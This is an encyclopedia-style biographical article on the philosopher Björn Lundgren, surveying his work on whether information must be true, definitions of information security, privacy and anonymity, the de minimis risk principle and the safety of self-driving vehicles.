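# Björn Lundgren: philosopher of information, privacy and AI ethics

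## Career, posts and collaborators

Björn Lundgren is a Swedish philosopher who works on information, privacy, risk and the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Lundgren's first publication, in 2015, was a short article on what counts as information. Since then Lundgren has asked when information is secure, what a right to privacy protects, whether decision makers may ignore very small risks, how safe self-driving vehicles have to be, and whether AI systems should replace people in jobs that consist largely of dealing with people. Most of this work falls under information ethics, a branch of applied philosophy that overlaps with computer ethics and studies what people may do with data and computing systems and how those systems affect people.

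Several of these questions are partly disputes about words, but rules depend on those words. International standards for information security are based on a definition of "secure", and road-safety policy on some view of what "safe" means. If a standard defines "secure" badly, an auditor who follows it will pass systems that are open to abuse and fail others that do what their owners need. In much of his work, Lundgren shows that a definition goes wrong in this way, then either proposes a better one or argues that the debate has focused on the wrong question.

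Lundgren is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR) at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, according to PAIR's page *Dr. Björn Lundgren*.

### Doctoral studies at KTH

Lundgren trained at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Its philosophers have long specialised in risk and technology, and the philosophy division offers doctoral studies in philosophy and in "risk and safety". KTH's *Dissertations* list, which begins in 2001, includes theses on the precautionary principle, radiation protection, workplace surveillance and moral responsibility in traffic.

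Lundgren's first journal article, *The Information Liar Paradox* (2015), was a five-page criticism in *Philosophy & Technology* of Luciano Floridi, the most influential defender of the view that information has to be true. Lundgren constructed a sentence that counts as information on Floridi's definition if, and only if, it does not count as information. The philosopher Macaulay Ferguson developed the same idea at greater length later that year. Lundgren's next publication, a 2017 reply to Jeffrey Goodman, defended Saul Kripke's thesis that people create mythical objects much as they create fictional characters.

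The Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency, the state body then responsible for emergency preparedness, paid for Lundgren's position at KTH as part of a project on information security culture, as Lundgren acknowledges in the article *Does Semantic Information Need to Be Truthful?* "Security culture" means the security habits and attitudes of the people in an organisation. Lundgren's project was probably part of *SECURIT*, Chalmers' research programme on the subject, which the agency funded from 2012 to 2017 and which included KTH as a partner. The funding helps explain why Lundgren's thesis starts with an abstract question about truth and then turns to computer security.

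In 2017 Lundgren took a licentiate, a Swedish research degree between the master's and the doctorate that requires the equivalent of about two years of full-time work and a shorter thesis. Like many students at KTH, Lundgren then built the doctoral thesis on the licentiate thesis. The licentiate thesis, *Semantic Information and Information Security*, consists of two papers, one on each subject in its title. The doctoral thesis of 2018, *Information, Security, Privacy, and Anonymity*, has five papers. It keeps the two subjects and adds two papers on privacy and one on technologies that strip people of their anonymity.

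Niklas Möller, an older philosopher at KTH, had taken his licentiate (2006) and doctorate (2009) in the same division. His doctoral thesis was *Thick Concepts in Practice*. A thick concept both describes and evaluates, as when calling a bridge safe describes the bridge and also commends it. Möller had written about safety and risk in these terms. In 2017 he and Lundgren published a paper that treats the security of information in a similar way, as something that no purely descriptive checklist can define.

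The other is Sven Ove Hansson, who has written extensively on the ethics of risk. Lundgren thanked Hansson, Möller, John Cantwell and others for comments on the article about truth and information. Hansson became a co-author a few years later, after Lundgren had shifted to writing about cars.

### Definitions and counterexamples

Lundgren works mostly by conceptual analysis, which involves proposing a definition of a term and then looking for counterexamples, or cases that the definition gets wrong.

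The word "alarm", which Lundgren discusses in passing in the article on truth and information, illustrates how a definition can be too narrow. Suppose someone defines an alarm as a signal that warns of a real danger. If burnt toast sets off the smoke detectors in a block of flats, there is no fire, but a false alarm is still an alarm. The definition is too narrow because it excludes this case.

The definer might fall back on "any loud noise that makes people leave a building", but that is too broad, because it would include a pneumatic drill in the stairwell. A third attempt could be "a signal whose function is to warn of danger, whether or not there is any". This definition handles the toast and the drill, but it wrongly excludes the alarm clock, which doesn't warn of danger.

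The definer can respond in a few ways. One is to amend the definition again, perhaps by replacing "warn of danger" with "call for attention", but this creates new problems, such as counting doorbells as alarms. Another is to hold that alarm clocks are alarms in a different sense of the word. A third is to say that the definition was only ever meant as a rule of thumb. All of these responses appear in the debates that Lundgren has joined, and much of the argument in those papers aims to rule them out.

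Philosophers usually want a definition to state conditions that are necessary, so that nothing counts without meeting them, and jointly sufficient, so that whatever meets them all counts. The toast shows that real danger is not a necessary condition, and the drill shows that being loud and emptying a building is not sufficient. In *Defining Information Security*, Lundgren and Möller (2017) require more than this. Following the philosopher Anil Gupta, they hold that a definition must have no actual counterexamples, have no possible ones, and capture the sense of the term. Because of the second requirement, their paper, like much of Lundgren's work, contains invented cases. For example, a definition of alarms as "warning signals used inside the solar system" has no actual counterexample, but a smoke detector on a spacecraft further out is a possible one, which shows that location has nothing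 to do with being an alarm. Lundgren and Möller also require that the definition help people to analyse real security breaches and the conflicts of values behind them.

An obvious weakness of the method is that it relies on agreement about cases. Repeating the story does little to refute someone who insists that the toast never set off a "real" alarm. Lundgren and Möller grant that intuitions about single cases vary, and when they meet such resistance they turn to what people use the word for. They argue that people have little reason to call a system insecure unless something about its state is undesirable. That is a better argument than a bare appeal to intuition, though it shifts some of the disagreement to what the word is for.

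Another worry is that ordinary usage may be a poor guide to policy even when everyone agrees on it. Lundgren's practice has changed somewhat in this respect. In *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity*, Lundgren (2020) still describes the approach as conceptual analysis, but asks which concept people need, given the values under threat. An existing definition of anonymity can then fit common sense and still be inadequate for the purpose. The test cases include harms that a good concept should pick out, as well as uses of the word that it should accommodate.

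New technology can also produce counterexamples that nobody thought of when a definition was written. In a 2024 paper, listed on PhilPeople as *Undisruptable or Stable Concepts*, Lundgren asked whether philosophers can design concepts robust enough to avoid such counterexamples. He argued that they can, based on a case study of one definition in the technological domain.

### Self-driving cars, Vision Zero and two EU projects

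After the doctorate, Lundgren moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and the work became more applied. According to the institute's page *Björn Lundgren*, Lundgren led a project on self-driving cars during 2019 and 2020, funded by the Swedish Transport Administration, the agency that runs the country's state roads and railways. In an article from this period, Lundgren argued that philosophers had spent too much effort on how a car should crash and too little on how safe it has to be.

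In the same years Lundgren consulted for the University of Twente on two projects funded by the European Union. According to the PhilPeople page of Mark Ryan, a researcher on SHERPA, that project ran from 2018 to 2021 with a budget of about three million and studied the ethical, social and human-rights implications of data analytics and AI. SIENNA covered human genomics and human enhancement as well as AI and robotics. In both projects, Lundgren mainly worked on ethical guidelines for AI and robots. Unlike journal articles, such guidelines have to be usable by engineers and officials who have no stake in the philosophical dispute behind them. A short 2020 article on digital contact tracing in the COVID-19 pandemic belongs to the same line of work. Lundgren planned both to improve the existing ethical guidelines for such systems and to question their foundations.

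In 2021 the Transport Administration again provided funding, this time for a smaller project to develop a new research programme on Vision Zero, the road-safety policy that the Swedish parliament adopted in 1997. The policy's long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. It shifts a large share of the responsibility from drivers and pedestrians, who bore most of it under older policy, to the people who design and run the system, such as road engineers, vehicle makers and public authorities. Road users will always make mistakes, the reasoning goes, so roads and vehicles should keep those mistakes from killing anyone. Lundgren's contribution dealt with self-driving vehicles and other new technology. A target of zero raises the awkward question of whether it is good enough for self-driving vehicles to be somewhat safer than human drivers.

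In 2021 Hansson, the road-safety researcher Matts-Åke Belin and Lundgren published *Self-Driving Vehicles—an Ethical Overview*. The paper surveys the realistic ethical issues such vehicles raise, from public conflict over their introduction to the level of accidents people will tolerate.

Lundgren's other main collaborator on risk is H. Orri Stefánsson, a decision theorist at Stockholm University. They work on the de minimis principle, the rule that one may ignore a sufficiently small risk or treat it as different in kind from larger ones. They argued against it in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2020. The risk researchers Aven and Seif defended the principle as useful in practice, and a reply to them appeared in 2022. Lundgren and Stefánsson then turned to a version by the philosopher Martin Smith, who defines the threshold without relying on probability alone. The exchange is typical of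 Lundgren, a large share of whose papers are short replies to named opponents. He has replied to some opponents several times, including at least three times since 2021 to Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who deny that there is a moral right to privacy.

### Umeå and Utrecht

Lundgren has also worked at Umeå University in Sweden and at Utrecht University's Ethics Institute in the Netherlands. The Utrecht affiliation goes back at least to April 2022, when Lundgren gave an invited talk, *New Methods and Approaches in Ethics of Technology*, to the research programme Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDIT). The programme brings together researchers from several Dutch universities who study technologies that unsettle social relations, institutions, norms or concepts. In October 2022 Lundgren helped to organise and chair a conference track on new approaches in the field, according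 to Utrecht University's record *ESDIT 2022*.

Lundgren's closest collaborator from this group is Jeroen Hopster, an assistant professor at Utrecht and a senior researcher in the consortium. Hopster's PhilPeople profile lists climate ethics, philosophy of technology and metaethics as research areas. In 2025, with first author Samuela Marchiori and five others, he and Lundgren proposed that governments supplement the EU's risk-based AI Act with attention to social disruption. Utrecht University's list of Hopster's publications includes a 2026 paper by the two with J. Anderson on how to define a socially disruptive technology.

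The Utrecht work suited Lundgren's training. Lundgren also contributed to a 2023 chapter on "conceptual disruption", which happens when a technology leaves people with no fitting concept, with two competing concepts, or with one that no longer matches their values. The first two cases look much like philosophers' counterexamples, except that they result from an invention.

### Erlangen and the philosophy of computing

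PAIR belongs to the university's Chair of Theory and Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, a German award for recruiting leading researchers from abroad. Lundgren focuses there on information ethics and the methods of AI ethics. The university's research database lists fourteen of Lundgren's publications, and the recent ones cover privacy and deepfakes, surveillance capitalism, social AI, and the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Forthcoming papers include *No Value Alignment Without Control* and an article with Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández on whether automated therapy is compatible with dignity. Lundgren has also used a seminar on algorithmic fairness to argue for changes in how digital ethics courses deal with trade-offs.

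In March 2025 Lundgren gave a talk at LMU Munich titled "Privacy is not power, but what is?", according to the programme of the *Workshop on Data Privacy*. The title contradicts that of Carissa Véliz's book *Privacy Is Power*.

Lundgren has also worked for the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP), which brings together philosophers and computer scientists. Lundgren was an editor of *Philosophy of Computing* (2022), a volume of revised and peer-reviewed papers from the association's 2019 conference, on subjects including epistemic logic, computer simulation and automated mathematical proof. In July 2025 IACAP held its annual meeting jointly with Britain's Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour. The University of Twente, Lundgren's client in the two EU projects, hosted the meeting. *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and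 AI* (Gaudl, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) lists Lundgren as one of six members of the organising committee.

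## Defining information, security, privacy and anonymity

The five papers in Lundgren's 2018 thesis cover information, then security, privacy and anonymity. In one of the two papers on privacy, he argues that any sensible definition of privacy as control has to take context into account, and in the other that privacy is a normative concept constituted by people's social relations. He continued to work on these subjects after his doctorate, and by 2020 he had come to reject any definition of privacy as control.

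### Does information have to be true?

Semantic information is information in the everyday sense of meaningful content, as opposed to the signals that engineers measure. Floridi starts by defining it as one or more data that are well-formed and meaningful. A railway timetable would meet this definition even if every departure time in it were wrong, so Floridi adds the condition that the data be truthful, which is known as the veridicality thesis. He prefers "truthful" to "true" because a good map is truthful but not, strictly speaking, true. Fred Dretske, an earlier defender of the thesis, held that false information is not a kind of information, just as decoy ducks and rubber ducks are not kinds of duck.

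Lundgren's objection in *The Information Liar Paradox* (2015) uses a single sentence, such as "This is not semantic information." The sentence consists of meaningful, well-formed data, so on Floridi's definition, whether it is information depends only on whether it is true. If it is true, it meets all four conditions and is information, so it must be false. If it is false, it fails the fourth condition, truth, and is not information, so it must be true. The paradox disappears if information can be false, because the sentence is then information and is false.

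Floridi's defenders could reply that the sentence is meaningless. In the longer article on truth and information, Lundgren points out that "This sentence consists of seven words" also refers to itself and is false, yet everyone understands it. He then constructs a second paradoxical sentence, roughly "Either this sentence is meaningful but not information, or it is not meaningful." If that sentence is meaningless, it is true, so anyone who calls it meaningless has to accept that a sentence can be true without meaning anything. Floridi's defenders could instead ban such sentences, as the logician Alfred Tarski did for formal languages, but then nobody could state the veridicality thesis itself in ordinary language. Lundgren concedes that the paradox doesn't refute Floridi outright, but it does make the thesis harder to defend.

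Floridi's own arguments include a "splitting test". The phrase "male constable" splits in two because a male constable is both male and a constable, but "false constable" doesn't split, because a false constable is not a constable. Floridi thinks "false information" behaves like "false constable". Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini objected in 2010 that he assumes what he is trying to prove. Lundgren adds counterexamples. If two witnesses contradict each other, the jury treats both testimonies as information while it decides which is false. A weather forecast is information on the day it comes out, even if it turns out to be wrong. Newton's mechanics did not stop being information when Einstein showed that it was false. Floridi could call Newton's theory truthful enough for most purposes, like a map, but then the same theory would be information for a bridge builder and not for someone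 calculating satellite clocks.

The other argument concerns contradictions. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, who introduced the notion of semantic information in 1952, held that a statement is more informative the less probable it is. On one of their measures, the content of a statement s is 1 − P(s), where P(s) is its probability. This fits ordinary cases, such as "We meet next Wednesday at seven", which is less probable and more informative than "We meet next week". But a contradiction has probability zero, so its content is 1, the highest possible value. The veridicality thesis avoids this result because it does not count contradictions as information.

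Lundgren avoids it by distinguishing being information, which doesn't depend on how the world is, from being informative, which does. A contradiction can then be information without being informative. Floridi had also worried that if false statements count as information, adding "not" to a true statement would no longer corrupt the information. On Lundgren's view, it still makes the statement uninformative.

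Lundgren keeps "veridical semantic information" as a subconcept because an account of informativeness needs it. This weakens the liar objection somewhat, because "This is not veridical semantic information" is just as paradoxical as the original sentence, which Lundgren discusses in an appendix. Veridical information is meaningful data that is true, so the new sentence looks like the liar paradox in different words, and Floridi could say the same about the original. The jury and forecast examples are better evidence because they don't depend on any view about self-reference.

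Other philosophers reject the veridicality thesis for different reasons. One argument, in *Information and Veridicality* (2022), is that the thesis must be false if information is to help explain human cognition. The debate continues, and Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, still counts the thesis among the central commitments of Floridi's theory.

### When is information secure?

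The CIA definition also lists properties that information must have to be secure. In the international standard that Lundgren and Möller use, confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised gets the information, integrity means that it is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can access it on demand. Lundgren and Möller turn this list into a testable definition: information is secure if and only if every part of it keeps all three properties.

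Availability is not necessary for security, as a time-lock shows. It protects its contents by keeping everyone out until a set hour, including the owner. Similarly, the seeds in the Svalbard vault would be no less secure if nobody could reach them for a while. The owner of a time-lock may be putting confidentiality and integrity first, but still gives up availability without giving up security. A defender of the standard could reply that nobody counts as authorised until the lock opens. This saves the standard's wording, but only by letting "authorised" stand for whatever the owner needs, which is close to Lundgren and Möller's own view.

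Lundgren and Möller argue that integrity isn't necessary for security either. If an artwork consists of fridge magnets that anyone may rearrange, changing the text does not make it insecure. Their case that confidentiality isn't necessary is weaker. When the Swedish Transport Agency outsourced its IT, foreign staff without Swedish security clearance got access to classified information. Lundgren and Möller suggest that it isn't obvious that security failed if those staff would have passed the vetting. But agencies vet people because they don't know in advance who would pass, so a security officer could reasonably call the access a breach even if all of them would have passed.

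The definition also counts some insecure states as secure. Edward Snowden, who in 2013 leaked documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), may have used fabricated digital keys to collect them. Lundgren and Möller imagine instead that he was authorised to access every file. He gathers the documents but has a traffic accident on his way to hand them over, and the NSA recovers everything. No unauthorised person has seen the files, so on the CIA definition there was never a breach. Yet the NSA would surely say that there had been one and that the documents were now secure again. Lundgren and Möller conclude that the CIA definition confuses a breach with its consequences. They also describe a case in which criminals take a system administrator's children hostage. The system is insecure from that moment, even if the police free the children before the administrator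 has done anything to it.

Treating security as a matter of degree doesn't help. Suppose the imagined Snowden does deliver the files, but the recipient dies in a police raid before using them. Confidentiality has certainly been lost, but the information is no less secure than it was after the accident.

Lundgren and Möller propose the Appropriate Access definition instead. Take some information I and a stakeholder H, meaning a person or organisation with an interest in it:

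Information I is secure for H if and only if each agent A has just the appropriate access, relative to H, to each part P of I.

"Just" rules out both too much and too little access, and "appropriate" means appropriate for H's needs. A time-locked safe is secure because its owner needs it to stay closed to everyone for now.

The imagined Snowden's access stopped being appropriate for the NSA once he was set on leaking the files, although his permissions hadn't changed. The information was therefore insecure for the NSA before he leaked anything. But for the many Americans whose privacy the NSA was invading, he was the right person to have access. Under the definition, then, whether the same access is appropriate depends on whose security is in question.

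Lundgren and Möller use this to criticise a supposed trade-off between privacy and security. Snowden says he reported his concerns to more than ten officials, none of whom acted. The NSA gave up the public's privacy partly to keep its programmes secret, but the ethical conflict this created led to the leak, which exposed them.

An obvious objection is that the definition is empty, since an engineer who asks what makes a system secure learns only that everyone should have the right access. Lundgren and Möller accept that it contains no checklist. They argue that no correct definition could, because any list will fail for some organisation, just as definitions of moral rightness fail when they name specific features such as kindness. Each organisation has to work out what "appropriate" means for it, with the CIA properties as a useful rule of thumb. People already adapt these properties to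 their needs. An intelligence service, for example, will care most about confidentiality, and many internet services about availability.

This is a good answer to what "secure" means, but it is less help to an auditor. Lundgren and Möller think the NSA would most likely have discovered the breach if it had considered Snowden's perspective, but to do that it would have had to know what a fully authorised employee intended. The definition may be right about the insider without enabling anyone to certify that a system is secure.

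### Privacy as control or as limited access

On a control account, people have privacy when they control access to their private matters, such as their bodies, belongings and personal information. On a limited access account, privacy depends on whether others actually have access. In 2020 Lundgren combined two older counterexamples into a dilemma for control accounts.

The first comes from William Parent. Someone who freely tells others every intimate fact about himself is in control throughout, but has less privacy afterwards. Someone who defines privacy as control can answer that privacy comes in degrees, and that people who share their secrets have less control over them from then on.

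Kevin Macnish's example is a problem for that answer. A man leaves his diary in a café and returns half an hour later to find a stranger holding it, but she hasn't opened it. He had lost control of the diary, yet his privacy seems intact. To accommodate this case, the defender might say that people have privacy to the degree that others respect that they should have control, as the stranger did.

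But that revision brings Parent's problem back. Suppose a couple accidentally leave a webcam streaming and reveal intimate facts to a large audience, all of whom fully respect that the couple should have control. On the revised account, the couple have lost no privacy, which is hard to believe. Lundgren argues that any account based on how well other people behave will fail in the same way.

The defender could instead define privacy as control over how one presents oneself to others. This handles both cases, but Lundgren replies that a person loses this kind of control only when someone actually gains access, so the definition is really a limited access account. He then argues that the right to privacy isn't a right to control either, because the right protects privacy and privacy isn't control.

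Menges (2020), in *A Defense of Privacy as Control*, rejects the first step. Menges gives the example of the philosopher Peter Railton, who spoke openly about his depression in a public lecture and let others put the text online. Menges finds it far from obvious that Railton lost any privacy, since he may instead have let his colleagues into his private life. On this view, privacy depends on "source control", which roughly means being the source, in the right way, of any flow of information about oneself. No information leaves the closed diary, so its owner keeps his privacy. The couple with the webcam never chose to broadcast, so they lose theirs. Menges's account therefore handles the cases in the dilemma but still differs from a limited access account. The disagreement is about whether Railton lost privacy, as a limited access account implies.

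Lundgren's arguments left another problem, since many people feel that control matters to privacy even when nobody looks. *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions* (Lundgren 2021) discusses a prisoner whose cell door has a hatch that someone else controls but never opens. The hatch violates the prisoner's right to privacy if that right is a right to control, but not if it is only a right that others not gain access.

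Lundgren's solution borrows from Hansson's right against risk exposure, which permits others to expose a person to a risk only within an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On Lundgren's account, someone violates A's right to privacy if they access A's private matters or put those matters at risk of access by anyone other than A. The hatch creates such a risk. So does a hacker who removes the protection from someone's personal files in the cloud, even if nobody ever opens them. Because private matters are always at some risk, Lundgren suggests counting only substantial increases in risk, or allowing Hansson's conditions to override the right.

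Now suppose that the hatch is a dummy and cannot open, but the prisoner doesn't know this. There is no risk, but the prisoner may behave as if someone were watching. Lundgren shows that a further clause could cover this case too, by forbidding others to make people believe that their privacy is at risk or leave them substantially uncertain about it. He doesn't endorse this clause, because he thinks it confuses the right to privacy with a right to know that one's privacy is protected. If defenders of a limited access account can always match the verdicts of a control account, neither camp can use verdicts about cases to show that its account is better. Powell (2025), in *Privacy*, argues more generally that philosophers have relied too much on thought experiments and intuitions to define the right to privacy.

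Jakob Thraine Mainz and Rasmus Uhrenfeldt defended a control account of the right to privacy in 2020, with data surveillance as their main example. Their version uses "negative control", roughly the ability to stop others who try to get at one's information. Lundgren replied in *Confusion and the Role of Intuitions* that a mere attempt to access private matters can violate the right if it carries a substantial risk, and he constructed a counterexample from their own assumptions. The Danish philosopher Lauritz Munch independently published an almost identical one. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt accepted that both counterexamples were genuine but denied that they had to give up negative control. They also offered a new account of how privacy relates to the right to privacy. This threatens Lundgren's larger argument, because his 2020 dilemma is about privacy itself and applies to the right only on the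 premise that the right protects privacy.

Mainz soon agreed with Lundgren about privacy itself. In *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, Mainz (2021) developed a version of negative control that avoids all the classic objections, then argued that it collapses into the access theory.

### Is there a moral right to privacy?

In *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy* (2022), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu deny that there is a moral right to privacy for these accounts to define. Their argument does not concern legal rights, and they assume that people have moral rights to their bodies and property, so they can still say that a burglar who reads a diary wrongs its owner.

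In an argument about gawking and stalking, they claim that if looking at someone briefly doesn't violate a right to privacy, continuing to look doesn't either. Lundgren replied in 2021 that this argument fails even on their own definition of the right. The argument also seems wrong because a month of watching a neighbour can reveal a job, an illness and an affair, while a glimpse of them leaving home reveals very little.

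Another argument is that people cannot control what information they gain access to, so others can have no right that they not gain it. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Lundgren's 2024 reply first denies this argument and then criticises the idea that the right to privacy is about what others know. Judith Jarvis Thomson had argued in 1975 that looking at or listening to a person can violate the right, but that merely knowing something about them cannot. People can avoid pressing an ear to the wall even if they can't always help overhearing a conversation.

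The most recent debate is over whether a moral right to privacy conflicts with God, who on the traditional view knows everyone's secrets. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, argues that it does not. Thomson's distinction would also help here, since an omniscient being wouldn't need to spy on people to know their secrets.

### The ability to be anonymous

Deanonymisation technologies identify the people behind data or messages that carry no name. They can harm the people they identify, and Lundgren argues that they can also harm people who are never identified.

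Suppose a man wants to ask about an embarrassing illness on a public forum but says nothing because he hears that software can match anonymous posts to the people who wrote them by writing style. Nobody has identified him, so on an ordinary definition he is still anonymous, but he can no longer count on being anonymous when he needs to be. Lundgren concludes that what is at stake is the ability to be anonymous, which he describes broadly as reasonable control over what people communicate.

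Lundgren appealed to control here in the same year that he rejected it as a definition of privacy, but the two positions are consistent. The anonymity chapter is about which value is under threat, not what privacy is. Still, the forum case has the same structure as the prison hatch, since something is lost even though nobody looks. "Reasonable" also needs spelling out, because few people would count it as a harm when a fraudster loses the ability to be anonymous.

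### Deepfakes and the reply to Munch

A deepfake is a fabricated but highly believable image, video or recording. If someone makes a fake sex video of a woman, its viewers learn no facts about her, so it is hard to see how the video could violate her privacy. In *Can Deepfakes Violate an Individual's Moral Right to Privacy?*, Lundgren (2025) asks the wider question of whether spreading or using false information can violate the right to privacy. Philosophers usually answer such questions from their preferred account of the right, whereas Lundgren uses only premises that defenders of every account have to accept. His earlier work on information is relevant because the woman's complaint could be quickly dismissed if information had to be true, since the video would then contain no information about her, but not if information can be false.

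False beliefs also play a part in the dispute with Munch. In *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, Munch starts from the view that people have privacy about a fact as long as others don't know it. The "alignment challenge", which is unrelated to AI alignment, is to explain how, on this view, someone can violate a person's right to privacy without reducing that person's privacy. In one of Munch's cases, a man hides a camera in someone's house but never watches the footage. In another, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs about Linda.

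Munch has two objections to Lundgren's idea that the right covers risks to privacy. The idea depends on a controversial general claim about rights, and it doesn't cover every case. Shoshana might reason so badly that there is almost no risk of her learning anything true, yet she still seems to violate Linda's right. Munch proposes instead that every violation of the right is a form of inquiry, in which someone wants the answer to a question and takes steps to find it. The man with the camera has started an inquiry without finishing it, whereas a woman who buys an X-ray device to spy on a neighbour but never uses it has not started one. This fits Thomson's view that acquiring the power to look violates no right.

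Lundgren replied in 2026 with *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy*, in which he maintains that knowledge-based accounts of the right face substantial challenges. His 2021 proposal already suggests an answer about Shoshana that doesn't mention risk, since it forbids access to private matters and she has read the diary. Munch's objection works only if access means knowledge.

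The X-ray device is a harder case for Lundgren, because buying it puts the neighbour at greater risk, and he would have to say whether the increase is substantial. Munch has trouble with the hacker who unlocks a stranger's files without wanting to read them. He accepts that people can violate the right inadvertently, and extends his account to steps that could form part of an inquiry. But if unlocking the files is such a step, buying the device would seem to be one too.

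## Risk, self-driving vehicles and the data economy

In Stockholm, Lundgren shifted from studying what words mean to studying which risks people may impose on each other. He and Stefánsson began with risks that seem too small to matter.

### Ignoring very small risks

The de minimis principle saves regulators work by letting them ignore very small risks. According to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, US agencies often set the threshold at a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of harm over a 70-year lifetime. The agency disregards anything smaller before it compares its options. Ignoring a risk in this way differs from accepting one for the sake of a benefit, as patients do when they take a drug they need despite its side effects.

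Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, build on Martin Peterson's criticism of earlier ways to set the threshold. Natural background levels are a poor guide, since some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious. Detectability is also a poor guide, because the same added risk can be detectable in one case and undetectable in another. If a substance raises the risk of death from about 0% to 0.5%, doctors can identify its victims, but if it raises the risk from 10% to 10.5%, they can't tell its victims from the other people who died. An exact number is arbitrary, because nobody can explain why a risk of 1.0 in a million is negligible and one of 1.00001 in a million is not.

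Peterson settled for a vague threshold and thought that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion was clearly below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that this depends on how many people face the risk. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for each would kill about a hundred million. The threshold therefore has to vary with a context that someone has to define.

That decision leads to a dilemma, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a new chemical gives each of ten million people a risk of death of one in two million. A regulator who considers one person at a time will ignore every one of these risks, even though the expected number of deaths is five and, if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is below 1%.

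To apply the threshold to the total instead, the regulator would have to predict the effects on future generations and whatever other chemicals companies later introduce, which no one can do. The regulator could compromise by ignoring any chemical with fewer than 0.1 expected deaths, but a hundred chemicals just under that limit would kill about ten people. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the principle either permits people to ignore a sure death or is unusable. A regulator could fairly answer that every analysis has to stop somewhere, and that a full cost-benefit analysis requires the same predictions about the future. The dilemma damages the principle more as a theory of rational choice than as a rough way to divide up an agency's time.

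They have a simpler argument against versions that allow people to ignore small risks completely. In their example, a risk analyst compares two playground paints that are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, the analyst has to rank the paints as equally good, although the toxic one is never better and sometimes worse. This violates statewise dominance, the rule that one should prefer an option that is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in some.

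In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) defended the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Most of the debate had treated risk as a matter of probability, but they also considered approaches based on uncertainty. An estimate of one in two million may come from decades of data or from a guess, and it seems more reasonable to ignore the risk when the data are good. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied by clarifying their dilemma. Their 2020 paper had already argued that the dilemma arises at any level of confidence for which someone sets a threshold. In the example, better data about the chemical would only make the regulator more certain of the five deaths.

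### Abnormal risks

Martin Smith's "normic" theory bases the threshold on abnormality instead. People may ignore an outcome if it would be abnormal enough, in the sense of needing a special explanation. If a 20-minute bus ride takes an hour, there must be some explanation, such as a breakdown. An opponent's better hand at poker needs no special explanation, however unlikely the hand was.

This solves one problem with using probabilities. Suppose a house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, divided equally between two types, and people may ignore risks below 1 in 15,000. They may then ignore each type considered separately, but not asbestos in general. With abnormality, combining the types doesn't change the verdict, because finding one type or the other is exactly as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two.

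The same rule causes a problem in the earlier example of ten million people. If each person's death would be abnormal enough to ignore, then so would the death of at least one of them, even though that is almost certain to happen. Smith could answer that a death needs no special explanation when the evidence is purely statistical. But then none of the ten million risks is negligible, and regulators could seldom use the principle, because their evidence is mostly statistical.

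Smith keeps probabilities for weighing the outcomes that remain. Standard expected utility is

EU(A) = Σ Pr(S) · u(A, S),

where u(A, S) is the value of action A in state S, and Pr(S) is the probability of that state. The normic version replaces Pr(S) with Pr(S | φ), where φ means that none of the sufficiently abnormal states occurs. On Smith's theory, it is rational to choose by either measure.

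Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, apply the playground case to this theory. A harmful paint is worth 1 normally and −1 if a child with the condition comes to play, which has probability p. Its expected utility is 1 − 2p, while that of a harmless paint is 1, but if the condition is abnormal enough, both score 1 on the normic measure. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers that one could accept this result or use standard expected utility to break ties. The tie-break works only for exact ties. If the harmful paint were a penny cheaper, it would score higher on the normic measure, and the cancer risk would again be ignored.

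Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that many abnormal conditions are cheap to treat and dangerous to ignore. Lyme disease, for example, can have vague symptoms that doctors easily miss. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone planning a trip who has no symptoms and knows of no tick bite may reasonably ignore Lyme disease, but the disease would need less explanation, and so be less abnormal, if they knew of a bite. Smith responds similarly to Lundgren and Stefánsson's example of extreme radon levels, which they consider both more abnormal and more harmful than ordinary ones. A high reading needs no special explanation if people know only that building materials release little radon on average, but it would if tests had already cleared the materials.

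Smith accepts that people may sometimes ignore even the worst outcomes. Suppose the road to one grocery shop passes some embassies, so driving there very slightly raises the chance of hitting a diplomat's car, wrecking peace talks and starting a nuclear war. If shoppers must take this risk into account, it could outweigh differences in price and distance. In their 2020 paper, Lundgren and Stefánsson set aside the positive arguments for ignoring tiny probabilities, partly because some of them involve infinite sequences. They still need to answer the shopping example, which involves nothing infinite.

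### How safe self-driving vehicles have to be

The debate about how a self-driving car should crash was modelled on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the Moral Machine experiment, Edmond Awad and colleagues used a survey with 26 million possible scenarios to ask the public whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* (2020), Lundgren argued that such answers are of little use for policy.

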